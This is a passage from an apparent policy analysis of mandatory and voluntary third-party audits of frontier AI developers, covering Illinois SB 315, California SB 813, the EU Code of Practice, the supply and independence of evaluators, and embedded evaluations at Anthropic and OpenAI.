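A legislature that creates new powers should therefore fund the staff when the law passes, not when enforcement begins. The EU will soon find out whether it waited too long. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it must either rely on the companies' own accounts of what their agents did or order access and investigate itself.

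## Required outside audits and the supply of qualified evaluators

A government that is short of investigators can require developers to hire outside auditors. Illinois will be the first American state to do so, under a law that requires large AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028. The government does not have to employ the auditors, but such a law works only if enough people can do the audits and someone in government can tell whether they were done properly.

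### What Illinois, California and the EU require

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that it covers large developers, defined by the same revenue and computing thresholds as in California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Levi and colleagues mention no state body that approves auditors in advance or repeats their work.

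The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance by a developer whose framework relies on poor tests.

California chose a voluntary scheme. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). They might still want to, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm can consider an audit as evidence, though not conclusive evidence. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

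In the EU, developers that signed the Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They are exempt if a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early (for instance with a public call open for 20 working days) and found nobody qualified. Developers that find nobody only have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Because a shortage of evaluators excuses developers from the duty, they have little reason to search hard.

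| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside check compulsory? | Yes, every year | No | Yes for signatories, with exceptions |
| Key date | First audits from January 2028 | Criteria for auditors due by January 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| What the outsider examines | Compliance and internal controls | The risks of a model or system | The model |
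| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The developer | The developer |

### How many evaluators there are

Few organisations can test the most advanced models. The AI Office selected 20 organisations when it looked for experienced evaluators to attend a workshop in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Some evaluators may not have applied, but the figure suggests a total in the tens.

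General AI assurance firms, which check things like bias, documentation and data protection in companies' AI systems, are much more common. Britain's technology department estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance, with about 12,600 employees, and that 84 of them specialised in it. Many assurance firms could probably check whether a developer keeps the records promised in its framework, but few could find out whether a model can help design a weapon.

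By a rough calculation, the new laws might create enough work to occupy 40 specialists full-time. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for models working against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. If ten developers each needed a team of that size for that long every year, the work would occupy 20 people full-time. Testing 20 major releases a year, with six people spending two months on each, would occupy another 20. Twenty organisations could perhaps supply 40 people between them, but if all ten Illinois audits started in January 2028, they would need 60 people at once. Giving each company a different audit date could ease the shortage without training more evaluators.

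The total also doesn't show shortages in particular fields, since a team that specialises in hidden objectives can't replace a virologist. And developers can reduce the supply of outside evaluators by buying them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

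According to the website of the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, the technology trade group CCIA opposed the Illinois timetable, arguing that no credible independent audit industry exists yet. CCIA represents companies that would prefer not to be audited, but the available figures give its argument some support.

### What happens when evaluators are scarce

A developer that must have an audit can't respond to a higher price by buying less, so the price can rise a long way. In Illinois, the limit is roughly the cost of breaking the law, which is a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, plus the damage to the developer's reputation. The laboratory trial with beginners cost $1.9 million by itself, so a thorough audit that included such a trial would cost more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

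A shortage of specialists can also lower the standard of audits. Suppose that ten developers need audits, and that specialists who would catch 80% of serious false claims have time for only six. Generalists who would catch 20% do the other four. The average detection rate of 56% is misleading, because developers choose their auditors and those with the most to hide will prefer the generalists. In the earlier example, a detection rate below 30% didn't deter false claims at all, so the law would have the least effect on the companies that most need auditing.

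Delay would be safer than a weak audit if the model stayed off the market in the meantime, but neither law requires that. The Illinois audit is annual and doesn't hold up releases, and the EU code lets a developer go ahead if it finds no evaluator.

In the longer run, high fees should attract new evaluators. A firm that expects yearly business from ten developers can afford to train people before its first contract, and Illinois left almost 18 months between signing the law and the first audits. Large consultancies have already taken an interest. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is to test models for Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. California's voluntary scheme gives firms less reason to invest, because nobody knows how many developers will use it.

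In the meantime, an audit law that raises evaluators' pay could draw staff away from public bodies, leaving fewer people to supervise the audits.

Governments can make better use of a small number of evaluators by accepting the same audit. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports that developers prepared for similar rules elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, agreed on common guidance for outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). This guidance should make such reports easier to accept. However, one team's mistakes could then mislead every government that relies on its audit.

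### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues measured the effect of this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an earlier study with the Indian regulator that later doubled its inspections. In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), but independent measurements found that 59% did.

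The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the rules changed:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer shop around.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

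Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

The evidence from Gujarat suggests that California's rule on payment is too weak. Under SB 813, a developer may pay its auditor a market rate but may not make payment depend on the result. Auditors in Gujarat knew that an honest report could lose them the next year's work, even if their contracts didn't tie payment to the result.

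Central payment would be easy to copy. Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and a similar levy could pay the auditors. If each audit cost $2 million, auditing ten developers once a year would require a levy of $20 million a year. Random assignment would be harder to copy because it requires several auditors who can do the same job, so a shortage of evaluators also makes it harder to keep them independent. If only two organisations can audit a developer's biology tests and one has recently worked for that developer, only the other can be assigned.

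Measurements are also harder to repeat for AI models than for pollution. A technician with a standard instrument can measure a chimney's emissions again and show that the auditor was wrong, but two honest teams testing the same AI model can get different results because one was better at getting the model to perform.

Some evaluators avoid the problem of payment by refusing it. METR doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations, though its website says that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models. It still depends on developers inviting it back, but this hasn't obviously made it less willing to criticise them. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access a few months later. But METR is only one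 organisation, and the donations that fund it may not be enough to pay for evaluations of every large developer if the law required them.

### Dividing the work between public and private auditors

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, propose a method for deciding which checks a government should do itself. They studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They split each audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and then take three steps:

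1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the information is sensitive, claims are expensive to verify, the risks are uncertain, or people outside the company could suffer serious harm. Highly critical work should go to a public body or to auditors it appoints.
2. For less critical work, ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most cheaply.
3. Assign each part of the audit accordingly.

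For AI, they would therefore give public bodies a direct role in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, overseen by a public body, could audit a developer's management and security and run tests that need only ordinary use of the model. They also think the case for public testing is stronger when there are few developers and models, and that private help becomes necessary when there are many.

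The method is a sensible way to organise the question, but the evidence for it is thin. Stein and colleagues observed how governments divide the work, but didn't measure whether the audits worked. They assumed that a good fit between the risks and the auditors makes oversight effective. Their example of heavy public involvement is aviation, but the FAA left much of the judgement on the 737 MAX to Boeing. A public body can be formally in charge of a step that its staff can't really perform.

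A jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US could need hundreds of employees for auditing, according to rough estimates. The EU AI Office's two enforcement units have 71 people, some of them lawyers.

A more radical proposal would give most of the work to private firms. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Competition would reward firms that find better and cheaper ways to test models, something a government department on fixed pay scales may struggle to do. It could also reward the most lenient firm, so the results depend heavily on how the government pays and punishes these regulators.

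Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled this choice in *Both eyes open*. Suppose a careful check costs a private regulator 10 more than a careless one, and developers learn which regulators are careful. They behave well under a careful regulator and cut corners under a careless one. If the government pays a bounty of 50 for each violation found, neither regulator collects it, because the careful one has no violations to find and the careless one misses them. The careless regulator still saves 10, so the bounty encourages carelessness.

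The three recommend paying regulators every time except when the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 50, the careful regulator in the example now nets 40. The careless one gets 50 unless the government finds out what it missed, so on average it earns less than the careful one if the government finds out more than 20% of the time. If the careless regulator would also lose a licence worth 150, the government only needs to find out more than 5% of the time.

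A harsh penalty for bad auditors can partly make up for a weak supervisor. California's agency will be able to suspend or remove an auditor for misleading reports or doubtful competence. But with only two or three qualified teams in a field, the agency may be reluctant to use this power for fear of leaving developers with nobody to audit them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines such an *embedded evaluation* as one that gives qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

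Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

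OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, from training data to OpenAI's own alignment tests. The terms are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

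| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A few models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests |
| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Redactions, and OpenAI must confirm facts learnt only from staff | Redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

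Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He is right, judging by the published terms, but OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its pledge, though so far with only one evaluator.

Good access for the evaluator doesn't guarantee good information for everyone else, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) show. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, which helps readers decide how far to trust the report but doesn't help them check it.

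A regulator could do that checking if it received the full version. Under Transluce's agreement, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, but no government body does. The AI Office can demand documents from developers, so it could ask for unredacted reports and get the results of months of work by specialists it couldn't have hired. Someone at the office would still have to be able to follow the evidence, so disclosure and expertise are complements here.

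These arrangements also remain voluntary. Both companies choose their evaluators, and either could end its programme after an embarrassing report.

### How much expertise it takes to supervise auditors

A government that relies on auditors has to judge them, though they know more about their own work than it does. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at the July workshop, where participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. It has also invited experts to discuss embedded evaluations in January 2027. One of its questions is how to take account of work that evaluators did under confidentiality agreements, since the office may never have seen the reports that best demonstrate their skill.

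Anyone scoring evaluators can confirm that an auditor holds no shares in a developer, but only someone who has tested models can tell whether the auditor's methods are out of date. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the US testing centre's entire annual appropriation, although the scheme would enrol auditors and take complaints about them, not test models.

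Experience in accounting suggests that a register alone is not enough. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections, the board found that the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The board picks many of the riskiest audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Still, these auditors were licensed, had long-established methods and knew they might be inspected.

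Suppose a regulator repeats a fifth of the work in each audit. If ten audits a year take 20 people in total, re-checking them would take four. But four people can't cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, automated AI research and hidden objectives. The regulator would need ten people, two in each field, so that it could still cover every field if one of them resigned. Relying on private auditors would then halve the number of specialists the government needs, instead of cutting it by four fifths. With 50 audits a year, 20 people could re-check the work of 100, which would be the full four-fifths reduction.

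Outside audits therefore save a government less than they seem to while there are as few developers as there are now. The ten specialists would spend under half their time on re-checks, leaving them time to run their own tests and keep their skills current. They would also have to be about as good as the auditors, because a supervisor who can't get a dangerous capability out of a model can't tell whether an auditor should have found it.
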